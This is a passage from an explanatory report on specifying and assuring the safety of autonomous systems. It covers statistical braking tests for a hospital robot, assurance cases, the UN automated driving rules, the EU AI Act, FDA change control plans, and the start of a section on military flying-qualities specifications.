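| Quiet, wet | 150 | 2.0% |
| Busy, wet | 120 | 2.5% |
| Crowded, wet | 30 | 9.5% |
| All contexts | 3,000 | 0.10% |

The test shows that the robot meets the overall limit, but not that it meets the limit in any single context. In crowded, wet corridors, the true miss rate could be almost a hundred times what the specification permits. The robot that misses 1 in 20 stops there, and none elsewhere, has a 21% chance of completing this test without a miss.

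With 500 stops in each context, the bound is 0.6% for each, and the faulty robot would miss about 25 times in crowded, wet corridors. Equal sampling is much better at exposing such a fault, but the raw miss rate, 25 in 3,000 or 0.83%, is about 17 times the 0.05% that the hospital would experience. Weighting each context's miss rate by its share of real stops recovers the hospital's figure. Wiesbrock recommends the same weighting for old test results that weren't sampled in proportion to use. Weighting works only if every context that matters has some results, and the tester must recalculate the uncertainty because a few trials may carry most of the weight.

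In a targeted search, the outcome of one trial guides the choice of the next. If stops lengthen under glare, for example, an algorithm might try glare with a worn brake, then add detergent. This can find a dangerous combination in far fewer trials than random sampling. Finding one proves that the failure exists, but the share of trials that fail doesn't estimate the failure rate, because the algorithm selects trials that are likely to fail. A search that finds no failure doesn't bound the failure rate either, unless it has covered every possibility.

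Importance sampling is a compromise in which testers oversample dangerous conditions and then correct for the oversampling. If detergent is present at 1 in 400 wet stops in use but at half the test stops, each miss on detergent counts as 1/200 of a miss. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) warns that large correction weights indicate a badly chosen sample, in which a few trials dominate the estimate.

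For the robot, engineers could sensibly search for failures during development, when they can still fix them, and then test each context separately for acceptance. Stops logged in service automatically follow the operational profile, so engineers can use them to estimate the overall rate.

### Making six claims at once

A robot exactly at the limit passes a 95% test about one time in 20, and with six contexts there are six opportunities for that mistake. The chance of at least one mistake cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, here 30%. Mathematicians call this the union bound, and *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) uses it to combine separate guarantees about a simulator's error into a single one. To keep the total at 5%, the tester allows each context only 0.05/6:

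*n* ≥ ln(0.05/6) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,790.

That makes nearly 29,000 stops in all. The bound holds even if the results in different contexts are related.

The hospital needs the correction if it will use the robot in whichever contexts it passes, because any one false pass would then put people at risk. If it will buy the robot only when all six tests succeed, 2,995 stops per context are enough, because a robot that does not comply in one context would still have to pass the test for that context, which happens at most 5% of the time. The longer tests also reject more good robots. A robot that travels at 1.0 m/s on dry floors and 0.78 m/s on wet ones complies comfortably in every context, but has only about an even chance of completing all six longer tests without a miss.

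Software updates raise the same problem, since each new version is another chance to pass a bad robot. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) gives each version a share of a fixed total error. If the first version uses half of the 5%, the second a quarter and so on, the total never exceeds 5% however many versions follow. For one of the robot's contexts, the first version would need about 3,690 stops, and each later version about 690 more than the one before. A manufacturer that updates often would soon look for evidence that requires less testing.

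### What simulation and earlier evidence can add

A simulator can produce thousands of crowded, wet stops overnight, but the simulated floor may have more grip than the real one. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) correct for this by running some trials both on the real robot and in a simulated copy of the same situation. They estimate real performance by taking the average over all the simulated trials and adding the average difference, real minus simulated, in the paired trials. If the simulated success rate is 80% and the real robot does 6 percentage points worse in the paired trials, the estimate is 74%. They tested robot arms handling objects and needed 20–25% fewer hardware trials to get similarly tight bounds.

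The guarantee holds only if testers draw situations at random from those the robot will face, and choose at random which ones to run on hardware. The simulator need not be accurate, but a poor one does not reduce the amount of hardware testing needed. Badithela and colleagues include a case where the gap between simulation and reality was too wide for the simulator to help. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) has the same aim but uses a different statistical method.

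These savings apply to estimates of average performance. Showing that failures are rare still takes many paired trials. Suppose simulation and reality agree in all 299 paired stops. By the zero-failure formula, they could still disagree in up to 1% of stops, and every disagreement could be a real miss that the simulator does not reproduce. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 2,995 paired stops, as many as testing without a simulator. A simulator is therefore more useful for finding the robot's failures than for proving that they are rare, unless engineers have good physical reasons to trust its model of the floor.

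Bayesian inference can take earlier evidence into account by starting from a belief about the failure rate and updating it with each test result. The starting belief must be a complete probability distribution, which is hard to justify. An assessor may be able to defend only a partial statement, such as "80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference, which considers every distribution consistent with the statement and reports the least favourable result. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), this can reduce the testing of driverless cars to a feasible amount if the initial confidence is high and all the tests used the same version of the software. The method shifts part of the burden of proof from testing to the evidence for the initial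 confidence.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a car that has driven safely through a winter and must now be assessed for summer. In the example, difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the paper assumes 90% confidence that summer is no worse. It also assumes 80% confidence, for each season, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. On those assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

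Their confidence figures look slightly too high. After 200 summer scenarios with no winter evidence, they report a worst-case confidence of 84.4%. But their assumptions allow an 80% chance that the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just above 1 in 1,000, which gives 82.7%. The broad result holds, since old evidence is still worth much less than new after a recalculation.

Under the "no worse" assumption, the robot's good results on wet floors support a claim about dry floors. The assumption doesn't apply in reverse, so the hospital's results from dry floors, which will be far more numerous, provide little evidence about wet ones.

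### The structure of the argument

An assurance case for the robot starts with the claim that, in the six listed contexts, this model with this software version misses at most 1 stop in 1,000, and that outside them it reaches a safe state within the specified time. This claim depends on four others.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The list of contexts is complete | Hazard analysis, logs, observation of the wards | A stop that fits none of the six |
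| The criteria are fit for their purpose | Injury estimates, approval by the people exposed | Someone hurt by a stop within the limit |
| The robot complies | Braking trials in each context, tests of the fallback | More misses than the limit allows |
| Monitoring will reveal changes | Trials of the sensors and alarms, audits of the logs | An exit from the domain that nobody recorded |

Part of the first sub-claim can be tested with the same statistics as braking. If staff classify 2,995 randomly chosen stops and each fits one of the six contexts, then, with 95% confidence, fewer than 1 stop in 1,000 falls outside the list. This test would not reveal a fire evacuation, which is much rarer, so the hazard analysis has to cover the rare cases.

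Writers of assurance cases often omit the argument for completeness by accident. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (Graydon, 2014) examines a popular diagram notation in which a side note labelled "context" can refer to a document such as a list of hazards. One reviewer may read the note as a definition of terms, which needs no checking. Another, reviewing a different part, may read it as an assurance that the list is complete and assume that a colleague has checked it. The system could then enter service with a significant hazard unaddressed. Graydon would use such notes only to define terms. In his example of an insulin pump, "the hazard log contains all credible hazards" becomes a separate claim, alongside the claims about electric shock and infection, and needs its own evidence. The robot's case should likewise claim explicitly that its list of contexts is complete, and support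 that claim with evidence.

The top-level claim must also cover what happens at the boundary, which makes it envelope-constrained. An envelope-constrained claim needs more evidence than a merely constrained one, such as the example in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources. The robot complies on wet floors only if its sensor misses at most about 1 wet stop in 1,100. Confirming that with 95% confidence takes about 3,300 independent encounters with wet floors and no missed detections.

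A third type in the same paper, the control-based claim, avoids much of that work by removing an ability from the system. If a mechanical limiter prevents the robot from exceeding 0.8 m/s, inspecting the limiter replaces the 3,300 encounters.

Published cases neglect the sub-claim about monitoring more than any other. In the review of 112 studies, at most 10% linked their claims to monitoring in operation. For the robot, monitoring would gradually fill the gap left by sampling by use. The first 100,000 stops in service would include about 1,000 in crowded, wet corridors. If none of those were misses, they would be enough to bound the miss rate there at 0.3%.

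### The Overarching Properties and the runway study

Aviation researchers have proposed a different division of the argument. The Overarching Properties are three properties that together justify approving a product:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour correctly and completely captures what the people who need the product want from it.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as specified under foreseeable operating conditions.
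- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the specification did not require has no unacceptable effect.

Intent covers the first two sub-claims in the robot's case, and Correctness covers the third. The case has no sub-claim for Innocuity, so if the manufacturer has included a remote-driving mode that the hospital never asked for, tests of the specified behaviour will not cover it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA are considering the properties as a basis for approving software, including machine learning, that existing standards cannot handle. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored study, applies them to a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown. "DAL A" is the most demanding design assurance level, for functions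 whose failure could be catastrophic. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a neural network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing. A flight management system compares the three sets of estimates and directs the autopilot.

The network came from earlier research and had been trained on images from a flight simulator. Its error, the sum of the mean squared errors of its two outputs, depended heavily on the lighting.

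| Test images | Error |
|---|---|
| Overcast | 2.7 |
| Morning | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 |
| Night | 15.7 |

The test used almost equal numbers of each, so the average is about 6.4, which describes none of the four conditions. We can't judge from the example requirements whether the night figure is acceptable, because they require the system to compute the angle to the centreline but set no limit on the error. Paul and colleagues treat the requirements as illustrations, but the omission matters because a system can't pass or fail a Correctness test without a tolerance.

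Innocuity caused the most difficulty. In conventional software, engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement and examine whatever is left over. They can't do this with the weights of a neural network, so Paul and colleagues instead require engineers to identify every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, including ordinary wrong answers to unfamiliar images, and to counter each one in the component or further downstream. Paul and colleagues concede that such a list is hard to prove complete for systems in real-world environments. The argument for innocuity therefore depends on the same kind of completeness claim as the robot's list of contexts.

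The downstream remedy is an alarm that sounds when all three networks give different answers for 10 consecutive cycles. Read literally, this requirement means the alarm would not sound if two networks agreed on a wrong answer. That could well happen at night if all three were trained on the same images, so relying on the redundancy requires evidence that the networks fail independently.

The study also requires engineers to keep the data used to develop a network separate from the data used to approve it, which guards against tuning the system to its test. It leaves open how to measure a network's failure probability and how to check that a dataset represents the operating conditions. It contributes a list of what an applicant would have to show, but does not provide the evidence that this runway system is safe.

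### When the specification itself is wrong

An assurance case can be logically sound, with excellent evidence at every step, and still support the wrong product. If 0.8 m is too long for a frail patient with a walking frame, a robot that passes 29,000 stops will comply and still hurt people. Shaw separates conformance to a specification from fitness for purpose, and argues that much of what determines fitness is never written into the requirements. She recalls a chemical plant whose managers had moved monitoring into a central control room. Experienced operators walking around the plant had been able to anticipate trouble from a new smell or a change of sound. They lost both cues in the control room, and no requirement had mentioned smells because nobody had thought of them as information.

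One reply is to make the quality of the specification part of the argument, as Intent and Graydon's separate completeness claim both do. This gives reviewers something definite to challenge, but it does not supply the missing knowledge. Specialists working within such a framework produced the runway requirements, which still had no error limit.

The engineers can also bring in people who know the setting. For the hospital, that means porters, cleaners and patients as well as managers. People often cannot describe what they do from habit, so interviews may not be enough. The engineers should also watch how staff and visitors move through the corridors.

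The most persuasive reply is to check outcomes independently of the specification. Shaw recommends an end-to-end check of whether the finished system serves its purpose. The hospital could try the robot in one ward first and record injuries, near misses, complaints and how staff work around the robot, even when every stop is within its limit. Such a trial can reveal a wrong criterion that no compliance test would find, but it is slow to reveal rare harms and exposes people to the robot while the hospital is still learning.

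An envelope-constrained claim reduces the damage from a context that the specifiers forgot, provided that the robot detects that the situation is unfamiliar. It doesn't protect against a wrong limit in a familiar context, because nothing there would trigger the robot to stop.

These replies make a bad specification easier to discover, but testing against the specification cannot fix it. The hospital should decide in advance which events will lead it to reconsider the specification, such as a new floor surface, a stop that fits no listed context, or an injury from a stop that met the limit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* proposes that every safety case state such triggers. Such an injury is the most important trigger, because a team that looks only at compliance would record the stop as a success.

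## How regulators use these specifications

A specification and its assurance case gain legal force when a regulator makes them a condition of approval. The details differ between industries, but the process usually has six steps:

1. The developer declares the contexts of use for which it designed the product and the performance it claims in them.
2. A reviewer examines the assurance case and often audits the developer's working methods.
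3. The reviewer runs confirmatory tests to check the developer's results.
4. The regulator limits the approval to the declared contexts and may add restrictions.
5. The developer reports on how the product performs in service.
6. The developer seeks renewed approval when it changes the product or its contexts.

For vehicles, countries differ most on the second step. The EU, Japan and South Korea use type approval, in which an authority examines each type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. The US and Canada use self-certification, in which manufacturers declare that their own vehicles comply and the regulator mostly acts later, by investigating defects.

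### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for vehicles that do all the driving within a defined operational design domain (ODD). The rules cover both systems that need a person ready to take over and fully driverless ones, but not driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control.

The forum adopted the same requirements twice because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose parties recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the US, Canada and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes UN Regulations as binding once a country applies them, and GTRs as non-binding templates.

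According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the draft GTR requires the manufacturer to first describe the system's ODD. The description must cover the system's geographic limits, the types, condition and speed limits of its roads, the weather and lighting, and the other road users and traffic it will meet. These headings largely match those in the ISO taxonomy. The rules then set duties for different situations within the ODD and at its edge. The table draws on Sidley's account and on comments that the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) sent to the US road safety regulator. Its last column lists what a tester would still need to know.

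| Situation | Duties | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal (ordinary driving) | Obey traffic rules, respond to relevant objects and events, react properly to priority vehicles, avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably | How often the system may make an error |
| Critical (a collision threatens) | Avoid the collision or, failing that, try to make it less severe | Which collisions count as avoidable |
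| Failure (a fault impairs the driving) | Manage the fault safely and fall back to a stop if necessary | How soon the system must react |
| Edge of the ODD | Hand over to a person or come to a safe stop | How early the system must detect the exit |

The UN rules require the manufacturer to describe the contexts of use, and they state the acceptable behaviour in general terms. Sidley notes that the rules set no objective, quantitative performance requirements, so the manufacturer has to propose the permitted variation in its safety case and persuade the reviewer to accept it.

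One duty in the draft appears to permit no variation: "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, called this standard unachievable because sensors can become obscured, other road users behave unpredictably and cars need distance to stop. Part of this objection is met because the duty covers only collisions that the ADS causes, which excludes those where someone else hits the car. But the duty still permits no collisions from the system's own errors, and no number of test drives can establish a rate of zero. The draft also requires the system to be free of unreasonable risk, which a reviewer can assess with evidence. The Alliance wants US regulators to rely on this second standard, which would be easier to enforce provided that someone defines how much risk is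 unreasonable.

The rules on stopping are also unfinished. UN documents call the safe state after a fallback a "mitigated risk condition". According to a proposal summarised in *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the requirements establish when a car must reach this state but not how it gets there or what the state looks like. Under the proposal, the car would be expected to be fully stopped with its parking brake on. In September 2026, the UK listed open questions, including how to define the state and what the car must do after reaching it. The answers also affect people outside the car, because a stationary car can block an ambulance.

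### The competent and careful driver

The draft's general standard is safety "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", a comparison with existing performance, which is one of the four bases for a threshold. The Alliance objected that the draft does not define this driver or explain how to demonstrate equivalence. Consumer Reports, which usually wants stricter rules than carmakers do, also called the comparison insufficient without objective criteria.

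The negotiators have chosen to leave the method open. A British proposal of May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the concept and allow for national differences. The proposal mentions two approaches a manufacturer can take. It can model a reference driver and compare the system with the model, or list the behaviours expected of a good driver and check for each one. Under a related proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, reviewers would not presume that either approach is better.

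The comparison can be made numerical for narrow situations, as an earlier UN rule shows. Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, includes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds to reach full braking. Its original version also has a pass mark for a slower car that cuts in ahead. If that car holds its speed and has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, as the car enters the lane, is more than

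*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term is the time needed when braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a delay before the brakes take full effect. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds, and at 20 m/s it is about 2.0 seconds. The acceptable behaviour thus depends on the context, and any test track can check it.

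The new rules rely on a safety case because nobody could write such a formula for every situation in a city. Regulators could still set shared minimum criteria for situations that are common enough to measure, such as cars cutting in, pedestrians stepping out and vehicles braking ahead, and leave rarer ones to the manufacturer's argument. Without shared criteria, two manufacturers can choose different reference drivers, and the one with the slower reference driver will find it easier to comply.

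### Review and reporting

Each manufacturer must run a safety management system, an audited set of procedures that covers development, production and use. It must also submit a safety case backed by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. In March 2026, Japan's representative told the World Forum that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

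This makes the reviewer very important. A type approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation 185, while the GTR allows a country to designate an assessor. Consumer Reports warns that in a self-certifying country the safety case could become an "unreviewed self-attestation", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its system is safe enough. The Alliance argues against review before sale in the US. It says that no jurisdiction can yet assess safety cases in the depth the draft proposes, and that the draft sets no timetable for decisions and provides no appeal. It also asks whether an "independent" reviewer may work for the manufacturer, and what qualifications a reviewer needs.

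The Alliance's questions about procedure deserve answers, but if regulators lack expertise, the better remedy is to build it. A safety case lets the manufacturer choose its own measures and thresholds. If nobody outside the company checks those choices, the public has little more than the company's word that the system is safe.

The 1958 agreement provides for mutual recognition, so a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether the rule on the competence of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive approved vehicles. The UK's representative answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. A lenient authority could therefore let an unsafe system into every participating market. Manufacturers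 can choose where to apply, so the participating countries have good reason to compare how strictly their authorities review.

Confirmatory testing gives the reviewer some independent evidence, but under the draft GTR it takes place only "at the option of the Contracting Party", and the draft does not define the scenarios precisely. The Alliance fears that authorities will repeat tests the manufacturer has already run. A sensible authority would instead choose conditions the manufacturer did not know in advance, because manufacturers can tune a system to a published test. A few dozen such drives can expose a false claim about common situations but, by the zero-failure formula, provide little evidence about rare ones.

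A British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no corresponding assessment and some assessments have no corresponding requirement. It listed aligning, simplifying or removing the assessment section as options. Until the parties decide, two authorities could reasonably check different things.

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) lists collisions, operation outside the ODD, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications among the reportable events. Manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required and submit safety data every year. Each vehicle needs a data recorder, and someone must be able to disable the driving system remotely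 and keep it off until it is reauthorised. This would let a regulator enforce a ban like California's on Waymo's freeway rides.

Reporting exits from the ODD is especially useful because it tests the declared boundary as well as the system. But raw counts are not enough. Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to state the miles driven with the system engaged, because regulators can't calculate a crash rate without them. A regulator judging a system in a specific context, such as Waymo's at freeway closures, also needs to know how often the system encountered that context.

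Crashes are also too rare to give early warning, so the European Commission has studied warning signs such as short following distances. In results presented to the UN working group in October 2026, it used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a US study of human drivers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, a measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and one based on time to collision scored 0.832. The results are promising, but automated cars may crash in different ways from people, and a measure based on following distance will miss a car that drives into a closed road.

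### When the rules take effect

News reports gave conflicting start dates. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) quoted a UN official who expected January 2027. The two instruments follow different procedures.

| Instrument | Legal effect | Start |
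|---|---|---|
| GTR No. 26 | Template for national rules | Established by the vote of 24 June 2026, but binding only where a country adopts it into its own law |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Binding on parties to the 1958 agreement that apply it | About 30 January 2027, unless too many parties object |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Mandatory national standard | 1 July 2027 for new vehicle types, 1 July 2028 for all types |

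*Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that the forum's vote itself establishes the GTR. Each country is then expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the regulation, and must notify the forum if it finds that it cannot.

The United Nations (2026) issued an official notice of Regulation 185 on 30 July. The regulation takes effect six months after that notice unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, so no manufacturer could yet obtain an approval under it in early December 2026. The Straits Times counts 62 parties, which means 13 objections would block the regulation. That is unlikely, since more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and all of those voted in favour. A party can also accept the regulation but decline to apply it from the starting date.

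China's standard covers two levels of automation, one that needs a person ready to take over and one that doesn't. Canada has consulted on adopting the GTR. In the US, NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until 31 July 2027 on topics including safety cases and work zones.

The guidance document meant to help authorities interpret the rules is late. It adds no obligations, but it explains terms and gives examples of acceptable evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that the responsible working party sent a revised draft to the World Forum in September 2026, for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027. On that schedule, Regulation 185 will take effect before the guidance is adopted, so the first authorities to grant approvals will have only a draft to guide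 them as they set precedents on matters such as the meaning of "careful driver".

Work on amendments has also begun, with final proposals due by January 2029. Japan has asked the group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing a manoeuvre. Such systems make it harder to reproduce a decision or find the cause of an accident. This weakens any argument in a safety case that depends on how the components work, so the case relies more on observed behaviour.

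### Aviation's proposed specifications

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is earlier in the process. In November 2025 it published draft specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA presents them as aviation's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act directs the EU to take those requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, but does not apply them to aircraft directly.

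The proposal builds on an EASA concept paper that gave applicants guidance on two levels of machine learning: systems that assist a person and systems that work with a person as a team. The guidance first distinguishes the operational domain (OD) of the whole product from the ODD of the machine-learning part. Applicants describe how people will use the system and set out the OD, with its limitations and assumptions. They then define the parameters of the ODD and trace them to the OD. Training and test data must adequately represent the ODD. In operation, the system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the ranges and distributions for which the applicant has shown good performance, and alert users if they don't.

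Tracing parameters gives a reviewer a concrete check. In the take-off example of Kaakai and colleagues, it would have revealed that cargo aircraft were missing, but not that air temperature was, because temperature appeared at neither level. The required monitoring would probably have missed temperature too.

EASA designed the first proposal as a general framework and planned a second for 2026 to build it into the rules for particular areas of aviation, such as aircraft design and air traffic management. Until both stages are complete, applicants have to agree requirements with EASA for each project. The concept paper says it is not definitive guidance. For the most critical functions, the unresolved problem is how to estimate a neural network's probability of failure, which also arose in the FAA's runway study.

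### The AI Act and the intended purpose

The EU AI Act applies the same approach to products as different as recruitment software and medical devices. Its central term is "intended purpose", which means the use the provider intends for the system, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider describes that use in the instructions, technical documentation and advertising, so it cannot claim a narrow use in its technical file and promise customers a wider one.

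For high-risk systems, several duties depend on the intended purpose. The provider must:

- identify risks from the intended use and from foreseeable misuse;
- test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined beforehand and that suit the purpose;
- use data that reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting of use, as far as the purpose requires;
- declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions.

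The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. For example, a recruitment program that is 95% accurate overall could be far less accurate for applicants with foreign qualifications, so an employer who hires mainly abroad could not rely on the declared figure.

The act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no number. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set one. Technical standards may eventually provide thresholds for some uses. For now, the duty to declare accuracy mainly helps buyers, who can compare products and hold a provider to its figures. It does not protect the people a system is used to assess unless someone checks whether the declared accuracy is good enough for them.

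Review is also lighter than in aviation or vehicle type approval, because providers assess their own systems for most of the sensitive uses that the act lists, including recruitment. Customers must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system in use. A customer who gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. ERTICO, a European transport partnership, reports in a notice on its page *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) that the amending law has entered into force. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish their work, but people will be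 subject for longer to high-risk systems whose providers do not have to declare how accurate the systems are.

### Approving changes in advance

Renewed approval is the hardest step to apply to software. Developers will delay useful corrections if every update needs a full review, but if no update needs one, the product gradually becomes different from the one regulators approved.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this for medical devices with the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new submission. The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, gives the plan three parts:

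1. A description of each planned modification, specific enough for the manufacturer to verify it.
2. A protocol that states how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result against acceptance criteria and release the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

The device must stay within its intended use. In one of the FDA's examples, intensive care software raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. If the plan covers retraining the software to give fewer false alarms, the manufacturer may release the new version only if it passes the agreed tests. If the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer cannot advertise that ability under the same plan, because doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm and nobody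 has reviewed the consequences.

In effect, the regulator approves a range of future products and the test that each must pass. Drug manufacturers have similar freedom within an approved design space. This approach works well for changes whose effects the manufacturer can measure with a test known in advance, such as better accuracy on the same patients or support for another scanner. It is much less suitable for adding new contexts, where the main risk is a hazard that the original test does not measure.

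As with the robot's software, each update is another chance for a bad version to pass, and developers who reuse the same test data gradually learn what scores well on it. A sound plan should therefore require fresh test data and limit the total chance of passing a bad version across all the updates it allows.

The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they need no new assessment. The UN driving rules are stricter on learning. Sandhu and colleagues report that the framework assumes the vehicle does no online learning that alters its driving. Manufacturers can still install new software, but the rules are vaguer on updates, and the Alliance worries that small changes to the ODD could require full recertification. In October 2026, the Netherlands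 proposed to audit how manufacturers manage their AI development, partly to avoid re-approving each new model. An FDA-style plan would work better for driving, because the authority would approve the tests and limits for each kind of change as well as the company's procedures. Adding snow or a new city to the ODD should still trigger a review.

### Testing on public roads

All these systems grant approval before anyone knows how often rare failures occur. Magnus Eriksson, a researcher at Lund University, makes this his main criticism of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), Europe's first type-approval framework for automated driving systems. The regulation divides its performance requirements into nominal, critical, boundary and failure scenarios, much as the UN rules do. It remains in force, and the European Commission amended it in 2026, partly to redefine automated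 valet parking.

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, starts from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three reasons why outsiders cannot understand an algorithm: companies keep it secret, most people lack the technical skill, and machine learning is hard for anyone to interpret. He adds a fourth, that some behaviour emerges only when a system interacts with an open physical environment. In his account, regulators respond by using ODDs to limit where automated cars may drive, testing overall behaviour in scenarios instead of inspecting how components work, and shifting testing onto the road and into the period after sale. He concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainty, that regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after launch, and that the public become subjects in a "continuously extended laboratory".

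The 2022 text of the regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for putting a system on the market. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this criterion takes about 30 million hours without a death, according to the zero-failure formula. A hundred test cars driving day and night would need 34 years to accumulate those hours, while 10,000 taxis each driving ten hours a day would need ten months. If regulators required this evidence before approval, no system could qualify on test driving alone.

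The main argument for monitored deployment is that human drivers also cause deaths, so if an automated system is safer, delaying it for decades would lead to more deaths. Driving on real roads also reveals contexts that nobody listed in advance. Societies accept a comparable arrangement for new drivers, who take a short test and gain most of their experience in traffic. The comparison is limited because a fault in shared software can affect the whole fleet on the same day, whereas a bad new driver endangers only the people near one car.

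The calculation also supports Eriksson's concern about who bears the risk. If the true rate were twice the indicative criterion, the fleet of 10,000 taxis would be expected to kill six people during those ten months. Part of the evidence would come from pedestrians and cyclists, who, unlike the passengers, never agreed to take part. Starting with a small fleet limits the harm, but it also limits what regulators learn about deaths. A hundred taxis driving ten hours a day would accumulate 365,000 hours in a year. Even at ten times the indicative rate, they would probably cause no deaths in that time, so a year without deaths would be weak evidence of safety.

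Monitored deployment is therefore reasonable only if the regulator can stop it based on the monitoring results. Before launch, the regulator should set the size of the first fleet, the near misses and exits from the operational design domain (ODD) that count against it, and the results that would halt its expansion. It should also receive the number of encounters in each context. The UN rules already require reports and a way to switch systems off remotely, but they leave the authorities to set the thresholds for doing so. An authority that waits until after an accident to set a threshold will be under pressure from a manufacturer with thousands of cars on the road.

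## Flying qualities of military aircraft

Flying qualities are how easily and precisely a pilot can control an aircraft. MIL-F-8785C, the US armed forces' 1980 specification for the flying qualities of piloted aeroplanes, sets numerical limits and varies many of them with the context, whereas the UN driving rules leave most of the numbers to the manufacturer. The buyer, a military service, chooses the requirements, and the contractor has to show that the aircraft meets them. *Background Information and User Guide for MIL-F-8785C, Military Specification* (Moorhouse and Woodcock, 1982) explains the limits and the evidence for them.

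### How the specification divides the contexts

Four labels determine which limits apply at a given moment.

| Label | Values |
|---|---|
| Class of aircraft | I: small and light<br>II: medium weight, low to medium manoeuvrability<br>III: large and heavy, low to medium manoeuvrability<br>IV: highly manoeuvrable, such as fighters |
| Flight phase | Category A: rapid manoeuvring, precise tracking or precise control of the flight path, as in air combat<br>Category B: gradual manoeuvres without precise tracking, as in climb and cruise<br>Category C: take-off, approach and landing |
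| Flight envelope | Operational, service or permissible |
| State of the aircraft | Normal, or with one or more failures |

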